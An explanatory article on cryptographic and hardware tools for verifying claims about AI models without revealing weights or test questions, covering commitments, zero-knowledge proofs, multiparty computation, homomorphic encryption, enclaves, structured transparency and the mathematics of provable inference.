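# Zero-knowledge proofs, secure computation and structured transparency in AI governance

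## The problem of checking secret AI systems, and the four tools

Verification without disclosure means checking a claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system while the evidence for the claim stays secret. Companies that develop these systems make many claims that other people rely on, such as that a model passed a safety test, that its training used no private records, or that the model answering customers today is the one an inspector examined last month. Outsiders usually have to take the company's word. Cryptographers and chip designers have produced four tools that could let outsiders check some of these claims: zero-knowledge proofs, multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and trusted enclaves. Most uses of these tools also need a commitment, a simpler device that fixes a secret so that its owner cannot change it without being detected.

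The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run the model on a vast number of examples and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at universities and blockchain companies, describes a model's design as a class of possible programs, where the weights determine which one the model is. In inference, the developer runs the trained model on a new input, such as a customer's question, and returns the output. Two models with the same design but different weights can behave quite differently, so a claim about a model is nearly always a claim about one particular set of weights.

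The weights are also what a developer least wants to show. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Training data can include medical records, or text licensed on condition that the developer not share it, and the training code contains methods competitors want. Inspectors have secrets too. A test loses its value once the developer has seen the questions, because the developer could train the model on them, and questions about making a pathogen may themselves be dangerous. A regulator confirming a test score has the same problem as a government checking whether a rival state is keeping to an agreed limit on training, because the material that would settle the matter is too valuable or too dangerous to hand over.

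Customers have a smaller version of the problem. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a customer sees only the result, while the provider can serve a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than it advertises, skip some of the data it was paid to train on, or leave out privacy steps it declared. Allen and colleagues express what the customer wants as an equation, Output = Program(Input). In their example, a user asks a chatbot about a medical symptom and receives a demand for payment in cryptocurrency. The user knows the input and can read the output, but cannot tell whether the model malfunctioned or a thief tampered with it. The equation covers only tampering and substitution, so a badly trained model can satisfy it and still give harmful advice.

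An inspector trusted by both sides could read everything and reveal only her verdict. But there may be no such person between rival states, or between a company and an agency it suspects of leaking. Depending on the tool, the methods below rely instead on the hardness of certain mathematical problems, on several parties not pooling what they know, or on the honesty of a chip maker. The choice among them also depends on who needs to learn what, which a framework called structured transparency addresses.

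### Commitments and Merkle trees

Suppose a developer wants to show next year that a file of weights has not changed since today, without publishing the file. It can run the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The developer publishes the string today, and an inspector who later receives the file can hash it and compare the result with the published string.

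A commitment is a fingerprint of this kind that is both binding and hiding. Binding means that the developer cannot swap the file for another with the same fingerprint, and hiding means that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file. A hash alone does not reliably hide short or predictable contents. If the secret is a test score between 0 and 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and look for the match. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string before hashing and reveals it only when opening the commitment. Both properties depend on the assumption that hash functions are as hard to reverse or fool as they seem, and neither side has to trust a third party. A commitment shows the inspector only that the file is the same one the developer committed to. The developer could still have committed to a dangerous model, or to one it never intends to serve.

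A Merkle tree lets a developer reveal one part of a file for checking while keeping the rest secret. The developer cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root serves as the commitment to the whole file. To open one block, the developer gives the inspector that block and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. The online tutorial *Merkle Tree* gives an example with eight blocks, where checking one block requires three other hashes. Each doubling of the file adds one hash, so a file of about a million blocks needs only twenty. The unopened blocks stay hidden if every block includes its own random string. A developer that logged its training this way could let an inspector pick a handful of entries and see only those.

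### Zero-knowledge proofs

An ordinary proof reveals more than the truth of its conclusion. For example, you can prove that some route visits every town on a map once and returns to its starting point by showing the route, but then the other person also learns the route. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; first version presented at a conference in 1985) opens with this example. The paper founded the field of zero-knowledge proofs, which it defined as proofs that convey nothing beyond the correctness of the statement. The party making the claim is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier.

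A game with two balls shows how this is possible. Peggy has a red ball and a green ball, and Victor, who is colour-blind, cannot tell them apart. Peggy wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. Victor shows her one ball, puts both behind his back, then brings out either the same ball or the other one, at random, and asks whether he switched. If the colours differ, Peggy can always answer correctly. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

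The game has the three properties that every zero-knowledge proof needs:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no cheating prover can convince the verifier, except with a probability that repetition makes as small as the verifier likes.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The formal test is whether the verifier could have produced a record of the exchange alone. Victor could, since he knows each time whether he switched.

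Zero knowledge has to hold even when the verifier breaks the rules, which is harder to achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a number theory protocol that leaks nothing to a verifier who follows the instructions. They note that a dishonest verifier could replace one of his random questions with a number he chose himself, and so get an answer he may have been unable to compute. The ball game has the same weakness: if Victor slips in a third ball, he can learn from Peggy's reply whether its colour matches the one he has just shown. Goldwasser and colleagues then construct a protocol that resists this trick. This matters in practice when the verifier is a foreign government or a competitor, which would have good reason to slip in a question of its own.

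The first examples all came from number theory. Soon afterwards Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that if secure encryption exists, every statement in a large class called NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP contains, roughly, the statements that anyone could check quickly given the right evidence. "The weights behind this fingerprint give this answer to this question" is such a statement, because a checker who had the weights could run the model. In principle, then, the technique covers claims about AI systems, but the result doesn't establish whether a company could produce the proof in practice.

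The early proofs also required the verifier to keep asking unpredictable questions. A company with millions of customers needs a proof that it can send once and that anybody can check. Modern systems provide this with succinct proofs, which are short and take far less work to check than repeating the computation. Allen and colleagues stress that succinctness and zero knowledge are separate properties, which blockchain companies often blur. Many products with "zk" in their names use only the succinctness, because the transactions they process are public anyway. The difference matters for a model with secret weights, since a proof that is merely succinct may leak information about the weights.

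A zero-knowledge proof guarantees that one exact statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Its soundness rests on mathematics, so the verifier does not have to trust a chip vendor. In the original definition, the verifier had to trust only the randomness of his own coin tosses. Today's succinct proofs also assume that certain problems are too hard for a cheating prover's computer to solve. The weak point is often the choice of statement. According to Xia and colleagues, a valid proof certifies an AI service only when the statement ties together the model, the input and the computation. If a provider proves only that "some model" produced an answer, the proof can be valid without showing the customer which model it was.

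### Multiparty computation

The prover in a zero-knowledge proof must hold all the relevant secrets in readable form. This works for a developer proving something about its own weights. It fails when the developer holds the weights, an inspector holds the test questions, and neither will reveal them to the other.

The tool for that case, multiparty computation, is older than the zero-knowledge proof. In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. He treated this as one case of a general problem in which several people each hold a private number and want to compute an agreed function of all the numbers. Multiparty computation protocols solve this problem. Yao's own applications included a committee vote in which nobody learns how anyone else voted, and a database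 query in which the user learns only the answer and the owner does not learn the question. If a model replaces the database, the query is very close to a confidential safety test.

A simple version needs only addition. Suppose a hundred hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a rare illness, and they hire two companies to work it out. Each hospital picks a large random number, sends it to one company, and sends the other company its true count minus that number. To each company, the numbers it receives look random. Each company adds up its numbers, and the sum of the two totals is the total number of cases.

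In this example, the hospitals must trust the two companies not to collude. Neither company learns anything useful alone, however powerful its computers, but together they can recover every hospital's count by comparing files. Allen and colleagues list non-collusion among the assumptions of multiparty computation, and add that the number of conspirators a protocol can withstand depends on its design. Yao stated a result in which the honest participants detect cheating however many of the others conspire, but he noted that a weaker requirement sometimes allows a faster protocol. Later designers have adopted weaker requirements, so the term "secure multiparty computation" does not specify how many dishonest parties a protocol tolerates.

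Multiparty computation has two further limits that matter for AI inspection. First, Yao pointed out that no protocol can stop a participant from acting as if her private value were different. A developer could therefore bring a well-behaved model to the joint test and serve a different one to the public. Preventing this requires a published commitment to the weights and a check that the tested weights match it. Second, multiparty computation does not by itself produce a proof that a court or newspaper could check later, although Allen and colleagues describe newer schemes in which several parties, each holding part of a secret, jointly produce one zero-knowledge proof.

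Multiparty computation hides the inputs, but the result can still reveal them. If two hospitals compute the sum of their counts, each can subtract its own count to get the other's. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about individuals. It is a mathematical rule for adding a measured amount of random noise to a computation so that the published result barely depends on any one person's record.

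### Homomorphic encryption

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before doing anything with it. Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the key compute on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result, which only the key holder can read. Ron Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that a version that could handle any computation might exist, but they could not find a secure one. The cryptographer Craig Gentry presented the first in 2009, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*.

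Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* compares computing on encrypted data to a jeweller who does not trust her staff. She locks gold and diamonds in a transparent box with gloves built into its sides. A worker can put his hands in the gloves and assemble a ring, but he cannot take anything out, and only the jeweller has the key. For AI, the box might contain a patient's question. The provider runs its model on the encrypted question and returns an encrypted answer. The provider learns neither the question nor the answer, and the patient never receives the model's weights.

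The analogy understates the secrecy, as Gentry says, because the worker can see the jewels through the glass. A provider working on encrypted data cannot see the data at all, and if it retrieves three stored files on request, it cannot tell which three it sent. The provider must process every encrypted input, because skipping half of them would reveal that those inputs did not affect the result. Breaking the encryption would mean solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe to be intractable. But the encryption protects only confidentiality. The worker could still make a different ring from the one the jeweller ordered, and the customer of an encrypted service has no evidence of which model did the computing. A customer who wants that evidence needs a proof in addition to the encryption.

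### Trusted enclaves and remote attestation

The last tool, the trusted enclave, is a protected area of a chip that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine. An operating system, and whoever controls it, can normally inspect every program on a computer, but a program inside an enclave is isolated even from them. Most mobile phones have an enclave, which guards data such as the template used to recognise the owner's face. Intel and AMD have since added enclaves to their server processors, and in June 2024 NVIDIA released a similar mode for its H100, a processor that companies use to run AI models. The industry calls this kind of protection confidential computing.

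Remote attestation lets a distant user check what code is running inside an enclave. Without it, the enclave's isolation would be of little use to them. The chip issues a signed statement that identifies the code, typically by its hash, and the user can compare that hash with the hash of a published version before sending any data. Allen and colleagues explain that an encrypted channel does not keep medical questions secret if the program receiving them forwards them to an insurance company, which they compare to whispering a secret to a gossip. Someone still has to read the code and decide whether to trust it, because attestation only identifies it.

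An enclave can hide a user's question from the operator of the machine, or a developer's weights from a cloud company or an inspector. It also guarantees that a known program produced the output. Both assurances depend on people and firms as well as on mathematics. The chip maker controls the system that makes an enclave's signatures believable, and Allen and colleagues say that nothing in the design would prevent a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid signatures for a false enclave. This would not necessarily let them read an enclave already in use, but they could place a counterfeit among the genuine ones. Current server enclaves also guard mainly against hostile software, so a user has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine. This is awkward between two states, because one may host the machine while the other has jurisdiction over the company that made the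 chip.

### The tools side by side

Allen and colleagues caution that these differences in trust make the tools hard to rank. A regulator may trust a domestic chip maker that a foreign government would not, so the last column of the table can matter as much as the others.

| Tool | What it hides | What it guarantees | What the guarantee rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The committed file, apart from any parts the owner opens | The file has not changed since the owner published the fingerprint | Mathematics |
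| Zero-knowledge proof | The prover's secrets, such as weights | One exact statement about those secrets is true | Mathematics |
| Multiparty computation | Each party's input from the other parties | The parties obtain the agreed result and learn only what it implies | Parties not colluding, and in many protocols mathematics as well |
| Homomorphic encryption | The data and the result, from whoever does the computing | Confidentiality, with no assurance about which computation took place | Mathematics |
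| Trusted enclave with remote attestation | Code and data, from the machine's operator | Identified code produced the output | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine |

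## Stating the claim and choosing a tool

Each of the four tools protects some secrets and leaves others exposed, so the choice depends on the claim. Suppose an AI lab wants to sell access to a new model. The law forbids the sale until an independent evaluator has tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator has written 400 questions that only a specialist could answer, and the model passes if it gets fewer than 40 right. The lab must then show its customers that the model it sells is the one that passed. The lab refuses to share the model's weights, and the evaluator refuses to share her questions.

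Real evaluators face the same standoff. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) of Google write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes outside tests have always required either the evaluator to risk sending her questions to the developer or the developer to risk sending its weights to the evaluator. Some evidence supports the fear of leaked questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong signs of leaked test material in the training of roughly half of 31 models. They also describe a pilot in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unreleased safety questions inside an enclave. Google did not see the questions, and the evaluator, a non-profit called AVERI, did not see the weights. The pilot covered only the test, so customers could not use it to check which model answered them afterwards.

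### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) proposed a framework for such cases in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They start with the flow of information the parties want, then look for a way to allow it while preventing other uses of the information. In the example, the weights and the questions go in and a verdict comes out. The approach draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that people care more about information flowing appropriately than about simply restricting it. Patients, for instance, tell their doctors things they would not want their employers to know.

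The central difficulty is the copy problem: once someone has a copy of a piece of information, the sender cannot control what they do with it. A lab that sends out its weights cannot get them back. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues consider this problem unsolvable, so their remedy is to let people get answers without receiving a copy. They name three further problems that make it worse:

- Bundling: the information someone needs usually comes with information they don't need. A barman checking a driver's licence wants to know the customer's age, but also sees her name and address. She cannot cut out her date of birth and show only that, because a loose date proves nothing.
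- Editing: whoever stores the information can change it before passing it on. The lab could retrain its model the day after the test.
- Recursive oversight: a trusted inspector could deal with the other problems by reading everything, but then someone has to oversee the inspector. An evaluator who held the weights of five labs would also be a better target for thieves than any one of them.

The framework divides a well-designed information flow into five components. One is input privacy, which means that someone can process information without being able to read it. It would let the lab's model answer the evaluator's questions without either side reading the other's secret. Multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption and enclaves can all provide it.

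Output privacy means that the people who receive the result cannot infer the inputs from it. If the evaluator publishes a score, nobody should be able to reconstruct a question from it. The main technical tool is differential privacy. The older method is to delete the sensitive parts, but this works poorly when they are hard to separate from the useful ones, as in a medical scan.

Input verification lets the recipient check where the inputs came from, or some fact about them. The evaluator needs to know that the weights under test match the fingerprint the lab has published. The lab may want evidence that the questions are the ones the regulator approved. Commitments, digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs can supply this evidence. A licence with suitable cryptography could prove to the barman that the customer is over eighteen and reveal nothing else.

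Output verification lets someone check the computation itself, for example that the model answered all 400 questions and that the agreed program marked them. Zero-knowledge proofs and remote attestation can both do this. A tax auditor normally has to read the accounts to check them, but combining output verification with input privacy could let her run specific tests on accounts she never sees. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues propose this as a way to avoid recursive oversight.

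Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement, for example by letting the lab retake the test or letting a ministry read the model's answers. A safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys is a physical version. Multiparty computation can split control similarly, so that no participant can start a new computation alone. In the Google pilot, the PySyft program ran code only after both parties had approved it.

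Not every flow needs all five. For household energy data, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues judge both kinds of verification unnecessary, because nobody involved would gain by falsifying the data. They also warn that a precise flow can still serve a bad purpose. A company could train an algorithm on encrypted records of people's online activity, keep every record private, and use the results to manipulate those people. The framework helps the designers of a flow get what they want, which may differ from what other people affected by it want.

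### Uses in AI governance

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests five uses for these components. The most developed is outside scrutiny of a company's model. A researcher proposes a question, the company approves it, and the researcher receives the answer and nothing else about the system. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, built this arrangement for a project to let outside researchers examine the recommendation algorithms of Twitter and Microsoft.

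Their second proposal closely matches the lab's problem. A public registry would list models and the audits they had passed, and cryptographic evidence would show users that their answers came from a listed model. Bluemke and colleagues also want companies to be able to check a therapy chatbot's replies against safety guidelines without reading the conversations. Groups that pool data or money to build a model could share control of it, and could collect accident reports from people who stay anonymous but prove that they work at a particular institution. The need for such reports became clear when Twitter users posted many screenshots, some of them doctored, of odd behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

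The last use is what Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield call regulatory markets. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a network in which various groups submit tests, developers run them on their own machines, and the network records which versions passed. The maker of an educational app could then check that its version of a model is approved for use with children.

Bluemke and colleagues argue that these systems must work together, as the parts of the internet do through open standards. They worry that companies will rush to sell incompatible auditing software, or that one firm will end up owning the infrastructure. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving which model gave an answer, identifies the model by the root of a Merkle tree built over its weights in a fixed format. If the evaluator's enclave in the lab's case hashed the same weights in another format, the two fingerprints would differ. Even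 if both checks succeeded, a customer couldn't tell whether the model that passed was the one that answered her.

### From the claim to the tool

The lab should begin by writing its claim as a statement that a computer could check. "We sell the model that passed" contains two such statements:

- The test claim: the model with fingerprint M, run with settings S on the questions with fingerprint Q, answered fewer than 40 of the 400 correctly according to marking program G.
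- The serving claim: the answer this customer received came from the model with fingerprint M, run with settings S on her question.

In symbols, let W be the weights and f(W, q) the model's answer to question q under settings S. Let G equal 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The test claim is then

G(f(W, q₁)) + G(f(W, q₂)) + … + G(f(W, q₄₀₀)) < 40,

where W matches M and the questions match Q. The serving claim is that y = f(W, x), where x is the customer's question, y is the answer she received, and W again matches M. The fingerprint M connects the two claims. The settings have to match as well, because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions. A lab could pass the test with a hidden instruction to refuse every question about biology, then sell the model without it.

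The next step is to list who holds which secret. The lab holds the weights, the evaluator holds the test questions, and customers hold the questions they ask the model. NanoZK hides the weights from whoever checks the proof, but the provider still sees each customer's question. The code that runs a model can also be secret, and it is easy to leave off the list. In the Google pilot, both sides were meant to be able to confirm that any hidden code could not send data out of the enclave. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering work, so nobody could check all of it this way. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.

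The parties must also decide who might cheat, and how. Cryptographers use three standard classes, which *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) sets out:

- A semi-honest party follows the protocol, but tries to learn what it can from everything it sees.
- A malicious party may break the rules in any way it likes.
- A covert party may also break any rule, but the protocol only has to catch it with some given probability. The class suits cheats who want to avoid being caught.

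A provider that would never steal the questions, but might carelessly let them pass from its logs into a training set, is closest to the semi-honest class. A dishonest firm with a licence to lose is covert. A hostile state that does not mind being caught is malicious, although states can also be covert. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) treats rival nations that have agreed to restrain AI development as covert, assuming that each will exploit gaps in the monitoring and comply only where detection is likely.

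The classes describe how a party behaves but little about its equipment. A state that hosts the data centre can open the machines. In *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, the research organisation FAR.AI concludes that signed statements from chips in an adversary's data centre are probably not enough if the adversary is a state. FAR.AI considers outside measurements, such as power use, harder to fake in some ways.

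Choosing a protocol for the wrong class of adversary can invalidate the result. A multiparty protocol designed for semi-honest parties protects only the secrecy of the inputs. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of such protocols, the correctness of the result rests on the assumption that nobody breaks the rules. A dishonest lab could therefore alter its messages and give itself a passing score. Protocols for malicious parties prevent this by making each participant prove that it followed the protocol. Some protocols for covert parties produce a certificate of cheating that anyone can check and that reveals no honest party's data, which would help a regulator justify a fine.

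A lab can also cheat without tampering with the computation, for example by testing thirty versions of its model and announcing only the one that passed, with a valid proof. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. The evaluator could prevent such selective reporting by requiring the lab to register M before the test and by publishing every attempt.

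It makes sense to choose a tool only after stating the claim. The test claim needs multiparty computation or an enclave, because neither side may see both the weights and the questions. For the serving claim, the lab already has everything it needs to produce a zero-knowledge proof, though the computation required may still rule this out for a large model. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, called optimistic checking, in which an answer is accepted unless someone disputes it. This works if at least one honest challenger is watching. If the weights are secret, the challenger would also need some way to rerun the model.

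Whichever tool the parties choose, they should state whom it requires them to trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that breaking an enclave's guarantees would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. In their pilot, Google supplied the model and ran the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. The researchers acknowledge that Google's role in attestation increases the trust others must place in it. An evaluator who suspected the lab would want a different company to run the cloud and check the attestation.

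| Claim | Tool | Party that must be trusted | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| These are the weights the lab registered | Commitment | Nobody, if the hash function is secure | Whether the model is safe, and whether the lab uses it |
| The registered model scored below 40 on the secret questions | Enclave with remote attestation | The chip makers, the cloud company, and anyone with physical access | Whether customers get the same model |
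| The registered model scored below 40 on the secret questions | Multiparty computation | Enough participants to prevent collusion | Whether the lab entered its registered weights, unless the protocol checks them against M |
| This answer came from the registered model | Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the mathematical assumptions hold | Whether that model passed any test |
| This answer came from the registered model | Optimistic checking | At least one honest challenger | Any answer that nobody checked |
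| The provider could not read the customer's question | Homomorphic encryption | Nobody, if the mathematical assumptions hold | Which model produced the answer |

The test claim and the serving claim fall on different rows, so the lab needs at least two tools, plus a commitment to link them. The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) similarly finds that no known technique solves the whole privacy problem in statistical work, and advises combining several from the moment the parties start listing threats.

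### Vague claims and revealing results

The easiest mistake is to start with a claim that no computation can check. No program can determine from a model's weights whether the model is safe. A lab that wants to advertise "cryptographically verified safety" therefore has to prove something narrower, perhaps that a model scored below 40 on a 400-question test. That proof would not show who wrote the questions. Even if the lab also proved that, the result would show only how one model handled those 400 questions, and the model may have dangerous knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

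A precise claim can also mislead if it refers to a program that does not do what its name suggests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of "training" code that ignores the training data and overwrites the weights with values prepared in advance. Someone who reran this code would get exactly the declared weights and confirm that the code produced them. The verifier has to read the code, or rely on someone who has, to know what the claim means.

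The opposite mistake is to protect the inputs carefully and then publish a result that reveals them. The two hospitals could work out each other's counts from the sum, so a better multiparty protocol would not have helped them, and an enclave or a trusted inspector would have leaked just as much by announcing that sum.

Repeating a computation can also expose people in larger groups. Suppose ten employees use multiparty computation to find that their average salary is 50,000 dollars. One of them leaves, the other nine repeat the computation, and the average is now 48,000. The total has fallen from 500,000 to 432,000, so anyone who saw both averages can work out that the person who left earned 68,000. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) studied this kind of leak in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, prompted by studies of the gender pay gap in Boston. They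 point out that standard security models do not cover what the result itself reveals, and they measured how much an attacker learns from repeated computations on overlapping groups.

A test of an AI model can leak more directly, because the model's answers are text. If the enclave hides the questions but returns the answers to the lab so that its staff can dispute the marking, an answer that explains how to grow a particular bacterium reveals what the question was. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could not see them.

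Even a bare score can leak information about the test, because the lab chooses which model to submit. A dishonest lab could train a model to do well only if the test mentions a certain toxin, then learn from the score whether it does. An exact score from 0 to 400 has 401 possible values, so it could in principle reveal the answers to eight yes-or-no questions about the test (2⁸ is 256), while a pass or fail could reveal only one. The evaluator would do better to tell the lab only whether the model passed, and to limit the number of attempts, since each one could reveal another answer.

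## Proving which model gave an answer

The lab can use provable inference to back its serving claim, that a customer's answer came from the model with fingerprint M. In provable inference, the provider attaches to an answer a proof that a particular committed model produced it. For years such proofs took too long to be practical for any model a company would sell. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a research prototype called FlashProve that can produce proofs for a model with 400 billion weights on a single graphics processor (GPU). A proof still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text without one.

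The proof has to account for everything the model computes. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by matrices (rectangular tables) of weights and applies a few functions that multiplication and addition cannot express. A step called attention also compares each token with every earlier one to determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server uses the scores to choose the next token of the answer, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

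### Committing to the weights and converting the model to integers

The provider commits to the weights before it answers any questions. It first expands them with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant numbers so that changing even one weight alters a large share of the expanded data. It then builds a Merkle tree over the result and publishes the root. Without the expansion, a dishonest provider could change a single weight and might go undetected, because the verifier opens only a few random blocks. In FlashProve, the preparation takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

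The provider must also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Computers normally run models on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and the rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that can vary with the software and with how many requests it is handling, so the same question can produce slightly different scores on different runs. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, a paper on an open-source proof system from the company MoonMath.ai, that one changed token changes every later token. A proof needs a function that gives one exact output for each input, so the whole-number version fixes a rule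 for every rounding.

Proof systems then do the arithmetic in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, with sums and products that wrap around like the hours on a clock. If p is 17, then 9 + 12 gives 4. In a field, a false claim becomes an equation with only a few solutions. A verifier who tests the equation at a random number from a very large field will almost certainly miss those solutions and detect the false claim.

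Wrapping could also let a prover cheat. With p = 17, a prover could claim that a sum is 4 when it is really 21, and the equation would still hold. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion (close to 2³¹) because numbers that size fit into one unit of the GPU's memory and multiply quickly. A single entry in a matrix product can reach 2²⁹, which leaves little room, so the proof must also include range checks showing that each quantity is too small to wrap. Solberg tested this by forging a proof that contained a wrapped value. The verifier rejected it, but accepted the same forgery after Solberg removed one of the range checks. Earlier systems such as zkLLM, from 2024, avoided the problem by using primes about 256 bits long, which easily fit any value in the model but made the arithmetic much slower.

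### Checking a matrix product at random

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Multiplying A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], with each matrix written row by row, gives C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19.

To check C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r, say (2, 3), and multiplies in two different orders:

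- Br = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38), and so A(Br) = (28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236).
- Cr = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236).

The results agree, as they must if C = AB. If a cheater had written 51 instead of 50, the second number in Cr would be 239, and the check would fail.

The check works only if the prover cannot predict r. A prover who knew r would be (2, 3) could replace the second row of C with (46, 48), and the false product would pass because 46×2 + 48×3 is also 236. The prover must therefore commit to C before anyone chooses r. If the verifier draws each number in r at random from a field of p elements, a false product passes with probability at most 1/p.

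The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in the 1970s. It also takes far fewer multiplications than redoing the calculation, about 50 million instead of 69 billion for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. But the verifier needs to see all three matrices, and in the lab's case one of them contains the secret weights.

### Sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, avoids this problem. It lets a prover show that a long sum has a certain total, and the verifier then needs only one value from each matrix. Here is one round for the entry 19 = 1×5 + 2×7.

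The prover turns the row (1, 2) into the line 1 + x, which equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The column (5, 7) becomes the line 5 + 2x in the same way. Their product is g(x) = (1 + x)(5 + 2x) = 5 + 7x + 2x², so g(0) = 5 is the first term of the sum and g(1) = 14 is the second.

1. The prover claims that the total is 19 and sends the verifier the three coefficients of g, which are 5, 7 and 2.
2. The verifier computes g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 and gets 19, as claimed.
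3. The verifier picks a random value of x, say 3, and computes g(3) = 5 + 21 + 18 = 44.
4. The prover opens its commitments to show that the two lines equal 4 and 11 at x = 3. Since 4 × 11 = 44, the verifier accepts.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that the total is 20. To pass the second step, it must send a different curve, such as 5 + 8x + 2x², whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 5 + 15 = 20. At x = 3 this curve gives 47, but the committed lines multiply to 44, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, so the cheat goes undetected only if the random x is one of them. The probability of that is at most 2/p, about one in a billion for Sable's prime.

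Each round halves the number of terms left, so a longer sum takes more rounds. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, which raises the cheat's chance to at most 24/p, or about one in 89 million. That would be enough if the verifier picked the random values itself during the proof. In a proof that the provider can send to anyone, no verifier is present to do this, so the prover derives each random value by hashing everything it has sent so far, a technique that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. A cheat can therefore try billions of variations on its own computers and publish only one that works. For this reason Sable draws its random values for sumcheck from an extended field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, which cuts the chance of escaping a round to about one in 10³⁷. Solberg puts the overall chance of error at about 2⁻¹⁰³, allowing for every part of the proof and for a small computing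 puzzle that the prover has to solve.

For a whole matrix product, the prover first uses random numbers to blend all the entries of C into one, much as r blended its columns in the example. A single sumcheck then covers the entire product, after which the verifier needs one value from each of the two matrices. If a matrix holds weights, the prover opens the commitment to them. If it holds the output of an earlier layer, the value becomes a claim about that layer, which another sumcheck checks, so the proof runs backwards from the answer to the question.

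### Proving the other functions by table lookup

Some steps in a model are not sums of products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions, and expressing an exponential as additions and multiplications would take a great many operations. Instead, the designers list every permitted input with its correct output in a table, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used appears there. This method is called a lookup argument.

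A simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero shows how it works. For inputs from −2 to 2, the table contains the pairs (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Encode each pair as ten times the input plus the output, which gives −20, −10, 0, 11 and 22. Suppose the model applies the function to −1 once and to 2 twice. The prover declares how often it used each row of the table, and the verifier checks that

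1/(X + 10) + 1/(X − 22) + 1/(X − 22) = 1/(X + 10) + 2/(X − 22)

at a random value of X. The left side has one fraction for each use, and the right side has one for each row of the table that the model used, multiplied by the declared count. If the prover had claimed that the function turns −1 into 1, the left side would contain 1/(X + 9). No row of the table could produce a matching term, so the two sides would almost certainly differ. In practice the prover uses sumcheck to add up the fractions.

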